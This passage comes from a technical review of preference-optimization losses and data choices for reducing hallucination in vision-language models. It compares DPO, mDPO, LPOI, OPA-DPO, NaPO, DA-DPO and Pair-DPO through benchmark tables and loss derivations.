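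| Training pairs | POPE | MMHal-V | LLaVA-Bench | MM-Vet | Object recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 86.40 | 2.75 | 80.85 | 43.94 | 68.13 |
| Original VLFeedback pairs | 86.31 | 3.00 | 83.10 | 43.21 | 68.03 |
| Rejected answers replaced with corrupted ones | 85.59 | 3.33 | 86.65 | 37.98 | 68.66 |
| Same, with familiar prompts only | 87.63 | 2.96 | 86.55 | 41.47 | 70.44 |
| Same, with GPT-4V's chosen answers only | 86.78 | 3.02 | 86.77 | 40.14 | 69.08 |
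| Same, with LLaVA-1.5-7B's chosen answers only | 87.52 | 3.01 | 88.64 | 42.16 | 70.13 |

The familiar prompts came from data LLaVA 1.6 had already seen during instruction tuning. Using only those prompts raised scores on POPE, MM-Vet and object recall, left LLaVA-Bench unchanged and lowered MMHal-V. Amirloo and colleagues concluded that new prompts brought no substantial benefit. However, the comparison changes variety as well as novelty, because the broader set draws on nine sources. It also tests only one way of improving prompts, and prompts about skills the model lacks might help more.

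With familiar prompts (the last two rows of the table), chosen answers from GPT-4V did no better than those from LLaVA-1.5-7B, a weaker model than the one being tuned. LLaVA's answers led to higher scores on four of the five measures, although most of the gaps were small enough to be due to chance.

However, LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers weren't a random sample, because the team used only those that GPT-4V had ranked best for their prompt. The prompts where LLaVA's answer ranked best are therefore mostly different from those where GPT-4V's did, and probably easier. The result shows that a developer can get useful chosen answers from a weak model by keeping its best ones, not that answer quality is unimportant. LLaVA-1.5-7B is also closely related to the tuned model, so its answers were probably more on-policy than GPT-4V's, which could have made up for lower quality.

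### Making rejected answers by hiding the image

Amirloo and colleagues also developed bias-driven hallucination sampling, which produces rejected answers without a stronger model. It exploits the language model's reliance on what usually appears together in a scene.

The method hides each image token (one of the vectors that represent the image) with a probability of 99%, so the model can use only about 1% of them. It then takes each sentence of the chosen answer, keeps the beginning up to a random point and has the model write the rest. If $y_{k,1}$ is the part of sentence $k$ that it keeps, $y_{<k}$ the earlier sentences of the chosen answer and $\tilde m$ the masked image, the new ending is a sample from

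$$\pi_\theta(\,\cdot \mid x, \tilde m, y_{<k}, y_{k,1}).$$

Each sentence starts from the correct text before it, so one invented detail doesn't spread through the rest of the answer. When the kept text starts with "yes" or "no", the method swaps that word for its opposite half the time. A separate model measures how similar the finished answer is to the chosen one. If they are almost the same, the method tries again up to five times, then lets the generating model write freely.

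POVID's noisy-image stage instead predicts one token at a time, always from the correct preceding tokens. This can replace only half of a two-word name, which produces nonsense. The next table compares these approaches on the same 5,000 POVID prompts and chosen answers.

| Rejected answers | POPE | MMHal-V | LLaVA-Bench | MM-Vet | Object recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4V's errors | 88.18 | 2.93 | 81.89 | 43.39 | 71.80 |
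| Masked image | 88.75 | 2.71 | 86.33 | 43.40 | 75.58 |
| Noisy image, whole sentence endings | 88.60 | 2.48 | 84.53 | 41.38 | 75.16 |
| GPT-4V's errors plus noisy image, whole sentence endings | 88.58 | 2.45 | 84.36 | 43.95 | 75.05 |
| GPT-4V's errors plus noisy image, one token at a time | 88.33 | 2.64 | 80.15 | 41.28 | 69.39 |

Masking did better than GPT-4V's errors on LLaVA-Bench and object recall but worse on MMHal-V. When the team repeated the comparison with LLaVA-1.5-7B's chosen answers from VLFeedback, masking again gave higher object recall (72.43 against 70.13) and a lower MMHal-V score (2.87 against 3.01), but its LLaVA-Bench score was also lower (86.68 against 88.64). A developer can therefore make competitive pairs without paying for a stronger model, though the best source of errors depends on the benchmark.

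The last two rows are the best evidence that obviously wrong text makes a poor rejected answer. Both use GPT-4V's errors and equally noisy images, but whole sentence endings led to scores 4.2 points higher on LLaVA-Bench and 5.7 higher on object recall. The other version did slightly better on MMHal-V. The whole-sentence version also includes a check that the answers differ in meaning, so readability may not explain the entire gap.

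Amirloo and colleagues suggest that DPO learns little from a nonsensical rejected answer because the model already assigns it a low probability. The arithmetic supports this. If training reduces the probability of a nonsense word from $e^{-10}$ to $e^{-20}$, the margin grows by 10, but the model's output hardly changes because the word's probability was already only 0.005%. Reducing a plausible wrong word from 30% to 3% adds only 2.3 to the margin but frees 27 percentage points for better words. DPO's gradient shrinks as the margin grows, so a pair with a nonsensical answer can lose most of its gradient without correcting anything the model would say.

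### One part of the pair against the loss

Amirloo and colleagues also compared three losses on this model, so the effect of one part of a pair can be compared with the effect of the loss. Each number in the table is the gap in score between two versions, regardless of which scored higher. The last row is the average gap between DPO, IPO and SLiC.

| What changed | POPE | MMHal-V | LLaVA-Bench | MM-Vet | Object recall |
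|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Prompts: varied or familiar | 2.04 | 0.37 | 0.10 | 3.49 | 1.78 |
| Chosen answers: GPT-4V or LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.74 | 0.01 | 1.87 | 2.02 | 1.05 |
| Rejected answers: other models' or GPT-4's corruptions | 0.72 | 0.33 | 3.55 | 5.23 | 0.63 |
| Rejected answers: GPT-4V's errors or masked image | 0.57 | 0.22 | 4.44 | 0.01 | 3.78 |
| Loss | 0.44 | 0.05 | 2.47 | 2.26 | 3.01 |

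On POPE and MMHal-V, nearly every change to the data had a larger effect than the average change of loss. On the other three measures, the data change had the larger effect in only five of twelve cases. Changing one part of the pair therefore mattered about as much as switching between three similar losses. The much larger gaps between whole datasets, such as RLHF-V and VLFeedback, may come from several parts changing together. The loss runs used all 17,000 POVID pairs, which probably exaggerates the effect of the loss.

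### Who labels the pairs

When Amirloo and colleagues replaced the 34-billion-parameter labeller with the 7-billion-parameter one in their online DPO runs, the tuned model's score fell by 2.5 points on MM-Vet and by 1.1 points on both LLaVA-Bench and object recall, while POPE was almost the same. Both tuned models scored below the untuned one on MM-Vet. On existing VLFeedback pairs, the smaller labeller matched the dataset's preference 79.1% of the time and the larger one 90.9%.

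Random labelling errors would weaken training. At the start, DPO gives every pair equal weight, and a wrong label pushes the model in the opposite direction. If a share $e$ of the labels is wrong at random, the average push is multiplied by $1-2e$. For the error rates on VLFeedback, that factor is 0.58 with the smaller labeller and 0.82 with the larger. If its errors were random, the smaller labeller should have changed the model less, but it changed the MM-Vet score more. Its errors may have been systematic, such as a preference for one style of answer. Chance could also explain the gap, since MM-Vet scores varied by 2.6 points across the five similar runs described earlier.

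A checklist can make up for some of a judge's weaknesses. Yu, Hong and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, the same model that they tuned, as a judge on five benchmarks of preferences between answers. With checklists, its average accuracy rose from 71.7% to 74.8%, just below the 74.9% of GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, though its accuracy on one benchmark fell by 1.6 points. The judge also still made mistakes, such as giving half credit for describing a door that the answer never mentioned. And because stronger models wrote the checklists, including the right answers, the labels still depend on expensive models even when the judge is cheap.

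### Vision-driven preference synthesis

Nam and Jeong gave the tuned model a hint about what the image contains, which improved the candidate answers before anyone labelled them. The hint lists what the original image shares with eight generated pictures, because an object that keeps reappearing is probably in the original.

With the hint in its prompt, the model describes the original image eight times, and the judge, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, picks the best- and worst-supported descriptions. DPO then trains the model to prefer the better description when given only the image and the ordinary prompt. The descriptions come from the model being tuned, but they are only loosely on-policy because it might not have written them without the hint.

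Nam and Jeong built 7,000 pairs for LLaVA-1.5-7B and trained on them once with $\beta = 0.1$. The share of descriptions with an invented object fell from 51.3% to 4.0% on Object HalBench, and AMBER's hallucination rate fell from 36.8% to 9.6%. Scores on three general vision tests rose by 2.0 to 7.3 points. However, the three AMBER measures they report don't include coverage, and the judge's instructions reward avoiding unsupported details but don't reward completeness. Some of the fall in hallucination could therefore come from the model saying less.

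They then changed one part of the method at a time. The score below averages five hallucination measures from the two benchmarks, and a lower score is better.

| Version | Hallucination score |
|---|---:|
| Untuned model | 25.24 |
| Full method | 3.72 |
| No hint | 7.14 |
| Hint from crops of the image instead of generated pictures | 4.76 |
| Candidate answers from Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 11.22 |
| Candidate answers from GPT-5 mini | 15.64 |
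| Candidate answers from Qwen3-VL-30B | 16.00 |

Unusually, Nam and Jeong repeated some experiments five times. Judging by the standard deviations of the five measures, the full method's average score varies by roughly 0.3 to 0.5 points between runs. Dropping the hint raised the score by 3.4 points, which is too much to be due to chance. Replacing the generated pictures with simple crops raised it by only 1.0, so the image generator may add little.

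Ranking the model's own answers, generated without the hint, lowered the score from 25.24 to 7.14, which is 84% of the full reduction. Candidates from stronger models worked much worse, even with the same images, hints and loss. This is good evidence for using on-policy answers, but stronger models probably hallucinate less, so their best and worst answers may differ less in accuracy and give DPO less to learn from.

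The choice of judge made little difference. Qwen3-VL-30B agreed with the default judge's selections 98.4% of the time and GPT-5 mini 95.8%, and the hallucination rate on AMBER stayed between 9.6% and 9.8%. All three judges are strong models, and picking the best and worst of eight answers is easier than ranking two similar ones, so the result doesn't contradict the finding that a weak labeller can do harm.

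Results on LLaVA-1.5-7B also overstate how much the method helps newer models. The hallucination score fell by 85% for LLaVA-1.5-7B but by only 14% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 22% for InternVL3.5-8B, which hallucinated much less before tuning.

### How the two answers should differ

Pairs seem to work better when one answer is clearly more accurate than the other. Nam and Jeong got an average AMBER hallucination rate of 13.2% with two candidate answers per image, 11.9% with four, 9.7% with eight and 9.4% with sixteen. More candidates widen the gap between the best and worst answers available to the judge, but each doubling widens it by less. If answer quality followed a normal distribution, the expected gap would be 1.1 standard deviations with two candidates, 2.8 with eight and 3.5 with sixteen.

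This is compatible with the case for VaPR's pairs, which keep style and length similar, because two answers can differ a lot in accuracy and very little in wording. The checklist method controls only the difference in accuracy. An answer earns extra points for correct details, so selecting the largest difference in score will tend to pair a long answer with a short one, and the model may partly learn to write longer answers.

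The answers in a pair can also differ in both correctness and the quality of the image they are based on. The main method in *VisualDeltas* (2026) pairs a correct answer to a high-quality image with a wrong answer to a low-quality one. Its control experiment isolates correctness by drawing both answers from high-quality images and keeping the other training settings the same.

Pan and colleagues argue that a larger contrast helps mainly because it comes with a better chosen answer, and that the quality of the rejected answer matters less. Their evidence comes from text models. In the masking experiments on LLaVA 1.6-7B, changing only the rejected answers moved object recall by several points, so rejected answers can matter a good deal for images. Nam and Jeong's test can't separate the two effects, because extra candidates both improve the chosen answer and worsen the rejected one. Pairing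 the best of sixteen answers with a randomly selected one would separate them.

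## Objectives that do make a difference

The best evidence against the claim that preference data matters more than the objective comes from losses that change what training compares. Ordinary DPO compares two answers for the same image. Several newer losses also compare two images for the same answer, which has lowered some hallucination rates by more than ten percentage points with the answer pairs unchanged.

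### DPO without the images

If DPO teaches a model to check its answers against the image, removing the images from the training data should make DPO less effective. In *MDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested this by running DPO on Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small open model, with and without the images in 10,000 pairs from Silkie, an earlier release of VLFeedback. On MMHal-Bench, the model trained without images scored about as well as the one trained with them, or slightly better.

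They argue that poor data can't be the whole reason for DPO's uneven results on images, because the loss itself lets a model ignore the image. Let $r(y,m) = \beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x,m)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x,m)\big)$ be the score of an answer $y$ given an image $m$, and split it into a part $t(y)$ that depends only on the text and a part $v(y,m)$ that also depends on the image. Then

$$\beta M = \big[t(y_w) - t(y_l)\big] + \big[v(y_w,m) - v(y_l,m)\big],$$

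and raising either bracket lowers the loss. A preference for one length or style raises the first bracket whatever the image shows. It also helps on thousands of pairs at once, while learning to see a particular object helps on only a few. Once a text cue has widened the margin, DPO's push weakens, and the pair has less left to teach about the image.

The experiment is weaker than the argument. Training with images had raised Bunny's score by only 0.17, from 2.11 to 2.28. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 2, the standard error of the gap between two models on 96 questions is about 0.29, so a model that had learned almost nothing could have matched DPO. Silkie also contains many text cues, because its answers come from 12 different models. Repeating the test on VaPR, whose paired answers differ by only a few words, would show how much of the problem comes from DPO and how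 much from Silkie.

### Two images and one answer

mDPO adds two terms to the DPO loss. The first keeps the chosen answer and changes the image:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} = -\log\sigma\big(r(y_w,m) - r(y_w,m')\big),$$

where $m'$ is a random crop that covers less than a fifth of the original image. Both scores are for the same answer, so $t(y_w)$ cancels, and the model can lower this term only by making the answer's probability depend on the image.

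The second term is an anchor for the chosen answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}} = -\log\sigma\big(r(y_w,m) - \delta\big), \qquad \delta = 0.$$

Its gradient is $-\beta\,\sigma(\delta - r)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x,m)$, which is the gradient of the imitation loss multiplied by a weight that shrinks as the answer becomes more probable. It has the same form as BCO's term for chosen answers, except that the reference point $\delta$ is fixed. The full loss is the plain sum of DPO and these two terms.

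Wang, Zhou and colleagues trained each model with DPO and with mDPO on the same 10,000 pairs, using the same learning rate, $\beta$ and number of passes.

| | MMHal-Bench score | MMHal-Bench, hallucination rate (%) | Object HalBench, hallucination rate (%) | AMBER, hallucination rate (%) | AMBER, coverage (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Bunny-3B, untuned | 2.11 | 58 | 43.0 | 64.9 | 75.6 |
| Bunny-3B, DPO | 2.28 | 56 | 44.3 | 58.9 | 74.1 |
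| Bunny-3B, mDPO | 2.96 | 42 | 27.0 | 37.7 | 67.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, untuned | 2.19 | 57 | 54.7 | 34.7 | 51.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, DPO | 2.14 | 65 | 49.0 | 34.5 | 55.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, mDPO | 2.39 | 54 | 35.7 | 24.5 | 52.4 |

On Object HalBench and AMBER, mDPO's lead over DPO is more than three standard errors for both Bunny and LLaVA-1.5-7B. Bunny mentioned fewer objects after mDPO, which could explain part of its improvement. LLaVA-1.5-7B hallucinated much less than before tuning and mentioned slightly more of the objects in the image, so it can't have improved just by describing less of the image.

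With Bunny, about half of mDPO's lead over DPO on MMHal-Bench comes from one of the benchmark's eight question types, questions that assume something false about the image. The score on these questions rose from 1.50 to 4.17. This is the gain one would expect from a loss that makes the model use the image, but each type has only 12 questions, so the result is uncertain.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues also removed the two new terms separately from Bunny's training. This gives all four combinations on fixed data.

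| | MMHal-Bench score | Object HalBench, hallucination rate (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| DPO | 2.28 | 44.3 |
| DPO and anchor | 2.36 | 40.3 |
| DPO and image comparison | 2.50 | 34.3 |
| All three | 2.96 | 27.0 |

On Object HalBench, the anchor alone lowers the rate by 4.0 points, the image comparison alone by 10.0, and the two together by 17.3. The image comparison depends only on the difference between two scores, so a model can satisfy it even if the chosen answer becomes less probable with either image. The anchor discourages that drop in probability, which may be why the two terms together lower the rate by more than the sum of their separate effects.

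The mDPO paper concludes that a proper objective can matter more than the scale and diversity of the data, because Bunny trained with mDPO on 10,000 preference pairs came close to Qwen-VL-Chat trained with DPO on 80,000. Bunny and Qwen-VL-Chat are different models, so the comparison can't support that conclusion. The paper's experiment varying the number of pairs for Bunny is better evidence, because mDPO improved with more data and DPO didn't.

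### Whether a cropped image counts as data

Under the rule used so far, mDPO's image comparison counts as a change of objective, but it also requires a second image, and choosing that image is a decision about data. Wang, Zhou and colleagues kept the loss fixed and tried four kinds of second image.

| Second image | MMHal-Bench score | Object HalBench, hallucination rate (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| None (DPO and anchor only) | 2.36 | 40.3 |
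| Unrelated image | 2.81 | 40.7 |
| Mildly altered copy | 2.82 | 32.3 |
| Crop of 20–50% | 2.92 | 33.7 |
| Crop of less than 20% | 2.96 | 27.0 |

With an unrelated second image, the image comparison didn't lower the hallucination rate on Object HalBench. Replacing the worst type of second image with the best lowered the rate by 13.7 points, about as much as adding the image comparison to DPO with the anchor (13.3 points). The gain therefore requires the image comparison but also depends on the choice of second image.

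For a developer deciding where to put effort, this gain still counts mostly as a gain from the objective, because a program can make the crops from images already in the dataset, with no new answers or labels. The main drawback is extra computing time, since the model has to process every chosen answer again with the second image.

### Later tests of the image comparison

In *LPOI*, a separate team (Pesaran zadeh, Oh and Kim, 2025) trained three models with DPO, mDPO and their own method, LPOI, on the same 10,000 pairs, again from Silkie. LPOI replaces mDPO's random crop with a list of images in which one important object gradually disappears.

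An object detector finds something that the chosen answer or the question mentions. The method covers it and draws a red circle around the gap, because the model might otherwise guess the object from its surroundings. A second model then checks that the chosen answer is now wrong, and if it isn't, the method tries another object. For a list of $L$ images, image $k$ has a share $(k-1)/(L-1)$ of the object's box covered. With $S_k = r(y_w, m_k)$, the loss is

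$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{list}} = -\log\prod_{k=1}^{L}\frac{\exp(S_k)}{\sum_{j=k}^{L}\exp(S_j)},$$

which falls when the answer's score drops steadily as more of the object disappears. For a list of two images it becomes $-\log\sigma(S_1 - S_2)$, which is mDPO's image comparison. LPOI normally uses five, and keeps the DPO and anchor terms.

| Hallucination rate (%) | LLaVA-1.5-7B, Object HalBench | LLaVA-1.5-7B, AMBER | LLaVA-1.5-13B, Object HalBench | LLaVA-1.5-13B, AMBER | Idefics2-8B, Object HalBench | Idefics2-8B, AMBER |
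|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Untuned | 49.7 | 31.9 | 44.3 | 30.2 | 6.3 | 7.6 |
| DPO | 42.3 | 33.7 | 38.3 | 31.8 | 6.0 | 8.1 |
| mDPO | 30.7 | 27.5 | 33.3 | 25.0 | 7.3 | 6.2 |
| LPOI | 24.3 | 26.4 | 24.3 | 22.3 | 5.3 | 5.7 |

On AMBER, DPO made all three models slightly worse and mDPO made all three better. For the two LLaVA models, mDPO's lead over DPO is about three standard errors, and the two methods' coverage scores were within two points of each other. This team used a much lower learning rate than mDPO's developers and trained the LLaVA models for one pass instead of three, so mDPO's advantage doesn't depend on a single training setup. LPOI's further lead over mDPO is less certain. It is clearest on Object HalBench with the 13-billion-parameter model, at 2.4 standard errors.

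Idefics2-8B hallucinated so little before tuning that no loss could improve its scores on these two benchmarks by much. Pesaran zadeh and colleagues therefore also tested it on HallusionBench, a set of 1,129 yes/no questions about misleading images. It scored 35.08% before tuning, 46.68% after DPO, 48.45% after mDPO and 49.78% after LPOI. Most of the improvement came with ordinary DPO, and LPOI's lead of 3.1 points over DPO is about one and a half standard errors. The untuned model scored well below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of the gain from DPO may come from learning to give a clear yes or no.

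LPOI's extra computation doesn't explain its advantage. One pass over 5,000 pairs took 2.2 hours with DPO, 4.0 with mDPO and 6.2 with LPOI. When each method had 20 hours, DPO completed nine passes and LPOI three. Idefics2's hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench was 43% before tuning, and after it 51% with DPO, 42% with mDPO and 38% with LPOI. Nine passes may have overtrained the DPO model, so giving each method equal time may have put DPO at a disadvantage. Pesaran zadeh and colleagues also repeated training three times at each of three dataset sizes, and LPOI's average stayed ahead.

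A model seems to need the comparison of answers as well as the image comparison, though the measured differences are small. On a smaller set of 5,000 pairs, LPOI without its DPO term, which compares answers, gave Idefics2 a hallucination rate of 44% on MMHal-Bench, no better than the untuned model's 43%. The full loss gave 40%.

### The image term and endless repetition

In OPA-DPO, the image term has a more dramatic effect on how answers end. Yang and colleagues add mDPO's two terms to a DPO loss that gives extra weight to the corrected sentences:

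$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OPA-DPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{language}} + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}}.$$

The second image is the original with 30% of its pixels masked. The ablations removed the terms in turn, each starting from the same fine-tuned model and using the same pairs.

| LLaVA-1.5-7B on AMBER (%) | Hallucination rate | Coverage | Answers that repeat without end |
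|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full loss | 11.6 | 47.9 | 0.6 |
| No image term | 15.4 | 50.7 | 15.7 |
| No anchor | 13.2 | 45.6 | 6.7 |
| Neither | 16.2 | 50.4 | 15.1 |
| No extra weight on corrected sentences | 12.6 | 46.2 | 0.4 |

Without the image term, about 158 of 1,004 descriptions got stuck repeating a sentence or phrase, compared with about six with it. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the share rose from 0.8% to 17.1%. These gaps are far too large to be due to chance. The change in hallucination is smaller, and it is harder to interpret because coverage also rose and an answer that never ends has more room for invented details.

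It isn't clear why an image comparison should prevent repetition. The anchor had no effect in the rows without the image term, even though it seemed more likely to help, since adding an imitation term to DPO solved a similar problem in the development of Mixed Preference Optimization.

### Where mDPO's advantage disappeared

*Debiasing Multimodal Large Language Models via Noise-Aware Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared DPO and mDPO on preference pairs from RLAIF-V instead of Silkie. Combining its results for LLaVA-1.5-7B with those from the mDPO paper gives a rough comparison of both objectives on both datasets, which most papers leave out.

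| Object HalBench, hallucination rate (%) | DPO | mDPO |
|---|---:|---:|
| Silkie pairs | 49.0 | 35.7 |
| RLAIF-V pairs | 32.0 | 35.3 |

On Silkie, mDPO lowers the rate by 13.3 points compared with DPO. On RLAIF-V, its rate is 3.3 points higher than DPO's, a gap small enough to be chance. Switching from Silkie to RLAIF-V lowers the rate by 17.0 points under DPO but only 0.4 under mDPO. The better dataset and the better loss each give most of the available gain, and combining them adds nothing.

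The text-cue explanation predicts this pattern. Silkie's pairs often mix answers from different models, while both answers in an RLAIF-V pair normally come from the same model, so RLAIF-V has fewer text cues for an image comparison to counteract.

The comparison is rough because the results come from two teams that used datasets of different sizes. Zhang, Tang and colleagues ran mDPO with its default settings, and mDPO's published learning rate is 20 times the one they took from RLAIF-V. Results on other benchmarks were also mixed. With RLAIF-V pairs, mDPO had a slightly lower hallucination rate than DPO on AMBER for both sizes of LLaVA-1.5. On MMHal-Bench, mDPO did worse than DPO with the smaller model and better with the larger one.

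They also used VLind-Bench, which tests whether a model relies on prior beliefs instead of the image. After DPO on RLAIF-V, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 39.4 for commonsense bias and 25.4 for language priors, where higher is better. After mDPO it scored 0.3 and 0.4. The untuned model had scored zero on both, so mDPO barely changed its scores, although the loss is meant to make models use images. Scores this low could come from giving the same answer to nearly every question. The 13-billion-parameter model scored 31.5 and 20.9 before tuning, and its DPO and mDPO versions differed by only about four points on each measure.

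Plain DPO on good pairs can also score much lower on Object HalBench than mDPO has on Silkie. Training with the ordinary loss on Nam and Jeong's pairs brought the same LLaVA model down to 4.0%, while the best result above from an image comparison is 24.3%. These results come from separate studies, but the gap is large.

### A loss for noisy pairs

Zhang, Tang and colleagues introduced both a dataset and a loss, and they came closer than most to testing all the combinations of data and loss. Their dataset, RLAIF-V-Bias, keeps the RLAIF-V pairs and adds two rejected answers to each question. LLaVA-1.5-7B generates one from the question alone and the other from the image alone. For example, one question asks whether the bear in a photograph of a polar bear is white, and the model's output from the question alone is that the bear is brown.

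Some of these rejected answers turn out to be correct, since most bears really are brown. The team therefore wanted a loss that wrong labels would disturb less:

$$\ell_{\text{NaPO}} = \frac{1-\sigma(\beta M)^q}{q}, \qquad 0 < q \le 1.$$

As $q$ approaches zero, this becomes DPO's loss. Differentiating it gives a push of

$$\beta\,\sigma(-\beta M)\,\sigma(\beta M)^q,$$

which is DPO's push multiplied by $\sigma(\beta M)^q$. The extra factor is small when the margin is very negative, as it may be when the label is wrong. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $M = -30$, DPO pushes at 95% of its maximum strength, while this loss pushes at 21% with $q = 0.5$ and under 5% with $q = 1$. At $q = 1$ the push has the same bell shape as KTO's, so it shares KTO's weakness of learning little from pairs that are correct but difficult.

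During training, the method sets a high $q$ for batches with small margins, on the theory that their labels are less reliable. The team checked this on 100 hand-labelled examples, and the wrongly labelled answers tended to have smaller margins. The final recipe uses DPO for the original pairs and the new loss for the added ones, with weights that also depend on the margins.

The table covers every combination of the two datasets and the two losses. In the noise-aware runs, the new loss applies to every pair and the changing weights are switched off.

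| | RLAIF-V, DPO | RLAIF-V, noise-aware | RLAIF-V-Bias, DPO | RLAIF-V-Bias, noise-aware |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Object HalBench, hallucination rate (%) | 32.0 | 26.7 | 29.0 | 27.3 |
| VLind-Bench, commonsense bias (higher is better) | 39.4 | 48.3 | 43.4 | 54.0 |
| VLind-Bench, language priors (higher is better) | 25.4 | 22.3 | 32.2 | 47.8 |

On commonsense bias, the objective matters more than the data. Changing the loss improves the score by about 10 points on either dataset, while changing the data improves it by about 5 under either loss. On language priors, the effect of the loss depends strongly on the data. The new loss lowers the score by 3.1 points on the original data but raises it by 15.6 on the new data, which has more doubtful labels for it to handle. On Object HalBench, all the gaps are under one and a half standard errors.

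The comparison is less clean because RLAIF-V-Bias has three pairs for each original one, which makes the datasets differ in size as well as content. It is also unclear whether the DPO run on RLAIF-V-Bias kept the changing weights, which can help one objective and badly hurt a closely related one on the same data. In the final recipe, the weights raised the commonsense score from 50.0 to 58.9. With the noise-aware loss on every pair, they cut that score from 54.0 to 21.9 and raised the Object HalBench rate from 27.3% to 36.7%.

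### Weighting pairs by difficulty

DA-DPO, the method of Qiu and colleagues, addresses the opposite problem, pairs that are too easy. It estimates each pair's difficulty before training in two ways. One is how much better the chosen answer matches the image according to CLIP, and the other is how much more probable the reference policy finds the chosen answer. The method converts each gap to a number between 0 and 1 by comparing it with the rest of the dataset. It then averages the two, giving more weight to whichever measure picks the chosen answer more reliably. Adding 1 gives a factor $\hat\beta$ between 1 and 2, with the easiest pairs near 2, and the loss is

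$$\ell_{\text{DA-DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\hat\beta\,\beta M\big).$$

DA-DPO in effect gives each pair its own $\beta$. The factor is fixed in advance, but it changes the shape of the loss inside the logarithm. Listing some pairs more often wouldn't have the same effect, so DA-DPO counts as a change of objective under the same rule.

Qiu and colleagues describe DA-DPO as giving easy pairs less weight, but that is true only later in training. The push to widen a pair's margin $M$ is $\hat\beta\beta\,\sigma(-\hat\beta\beta M)$, so at $M = 0$ an easy pair with $\hat\beta = 2$ gets twice the push of a hard pair with $\hat\beta = 1$. The two are equal when $e^{\beta M} = 1+\sqrt{2}$, which is a margin of about 4.4 at their setting of $\beta = 0.2$. At a margin of 10, the easy pair gets only about 30% as much push as the hard one. DA-DPO therefore learns easy pairs quickly and then mostly stops,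 whereas plain DPO keeps widening their margins.

In training on BPO, the method reduced the gap in reward between the easiest and hardest quarters of the held-out pairs across three random seeds, as the weighting formula implies it should. A smaller gap doesn't itself show that answers improve, but Qiu and colleagues also report better results than DPO on hallucination and general benchmarks. These results don't show that choosing a loss matters more than choosing harder pairs. VaPR deals with easy pairs by changing the data instead, and keeps plain DPO.

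### A second real image

Cropping can create a new shortcut, because the model may learn to recognise cropped images without checking whether they support the answer. Pair-DPO avoids this by using two real images for which the same question has different answers. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues developed it in *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* (2026) for microscope slides of tumours. Many models answer questions about these slides almost as well when given a blank slide instead.

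For a question such as whether a breast tumour contains necrosis (dead tissue), they take one slide whose pathology report says it does and another whose report says it doesn't. Both slides show the same type of cancer and come from the same hospital, so differences in staining or scanning shouldn't give the answer away. Let $y_A$ be the right answer for slide $m_A$ and $y_B$ the right answer for slide $m_B$. The loss is

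$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = -\tfrac12\log\sigma\big(r(y_A,m_A)-r(y_A,m_B)\big) - \tfrac12\log\sigma\big(r(y_B,m_B)-r(y_B,m_A)\big).$$

Each half is mDPO's image comparison with a real slide instead of the cropped image. Anything the model has learned about an answer from the question alone cancels out within each half.

Ordinary DPO on the same two slides would get much of this protection from the data. It would prefer $y_A$ to $y_B$ on the first slide and $y_B$ to $y_A$ on the second, and its two margins add up to the same total, because

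$$\begin{aligned}&[r(y_A,m_A)-r(y_A,m_B)]+[r(y_B,m_B)-r(y_B,m_A)]\\ &\quad=[r(y_A,m_A)-r(y_B,m_A)]+[r(y_B,m_B)-r(y_A,m_B)].\end{aligned}$$

The two losses therefore have the same gradient while all the margins are near zero. A preference for $y_A$ based on text alone would also raise one of DPO's margins by $s$ and lower the other by $s$, which increases the combined loss if the margins start out equal. Mirrored pairs can thus make a text shortcut useless even with the standard DPO loss.

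Zhang, Zhou and colleagues compared mDPO, Pair-DPO and plain imitation, training each for 2,000 steps from the same fine-tuned model. For mDPO, they made the second slide by removing the diseased regions from the first. They measured evidence-weighted accuracy, which combines accuracy with the improvement over a blank slide. They also measured direction, which is how often a change of answer between paired slides goes the right way (50% expected by chance), and sensitivity, which is how far the model's answer probabilities move between the paired slides, on a scale from 0 to 2.

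| Training | Evidence-weighted accuracy | Direction (%) | Sensitivity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Imitation | 12.55 | 60.5 | 0.084 |
| Imitation and mDPO | 13.94 | 60.7 | 0.090 |
| Imitation and Pair-DPO | 15.29 | 65.5 | 0.108 |
| mDPO pairs only | 13.88 | 57.7 | 0.067 |
| Pair-DPO pairs only | 16.69 | 64.8 | 0.190 |

The imitation run and the run that added Pair-DPO used the same slides and questions, so the gap between their rows is an effect of the objective. The 95% intervals overlap for evidence-weighted accuracy and direction but not for sensitivity. Even the highest sensitivity, 0.190, is a small part of the possible range. On the questions used for the score of 15.29, the model was right 67.35% of the time with the slide and 57.76% without it, a difference of 9.6 percentage points, so the score should not be read as a percentage-point gain.

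The gap between mDPO and Pair-DPO comes mainly from the data, since the formulas are similar and the methods differ most in the second slide. Training the model only on slides with regions removed made it less sensitive, perhaps because it learned to recognise the removal. Unlike a crop, a real second image also takes work to find, because someone has to establish that the answer changes.

The team then tested Pair-DPO on everyday photographs from NaturalBench, which asks the same question about two images with different answers. They trained eight models, including Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, on 1,886 of its pairs. A group of two questions about two images counts as correct only if all four answers are right. Training the models to imitate the right answers raised this group accuracy by 5.1 to 10.0 points, and Pair-DPO added another 0.1 to 4.3. Sensitivity was 6% to 25% higher with Pair-DPO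 than with imitation, and the difference was clear on six of the eight models.

| Qwen3-VL-8B on NaturalBench | Group accuracy (%) | Sensitivity |
|---|---:|---:|
| Untuned | 30.3 | 1.129 |
| Imitation | 38.9 | 1.184 |
| Similar image whose answer may be the same | 37.4 | 1.161 |
| Both answers ranked on both images | 37.6 | 1.260 |
| Comparison with no image | 41.0 | 1.239 |
| Pair-DPO | 39.8 | 1.277 |

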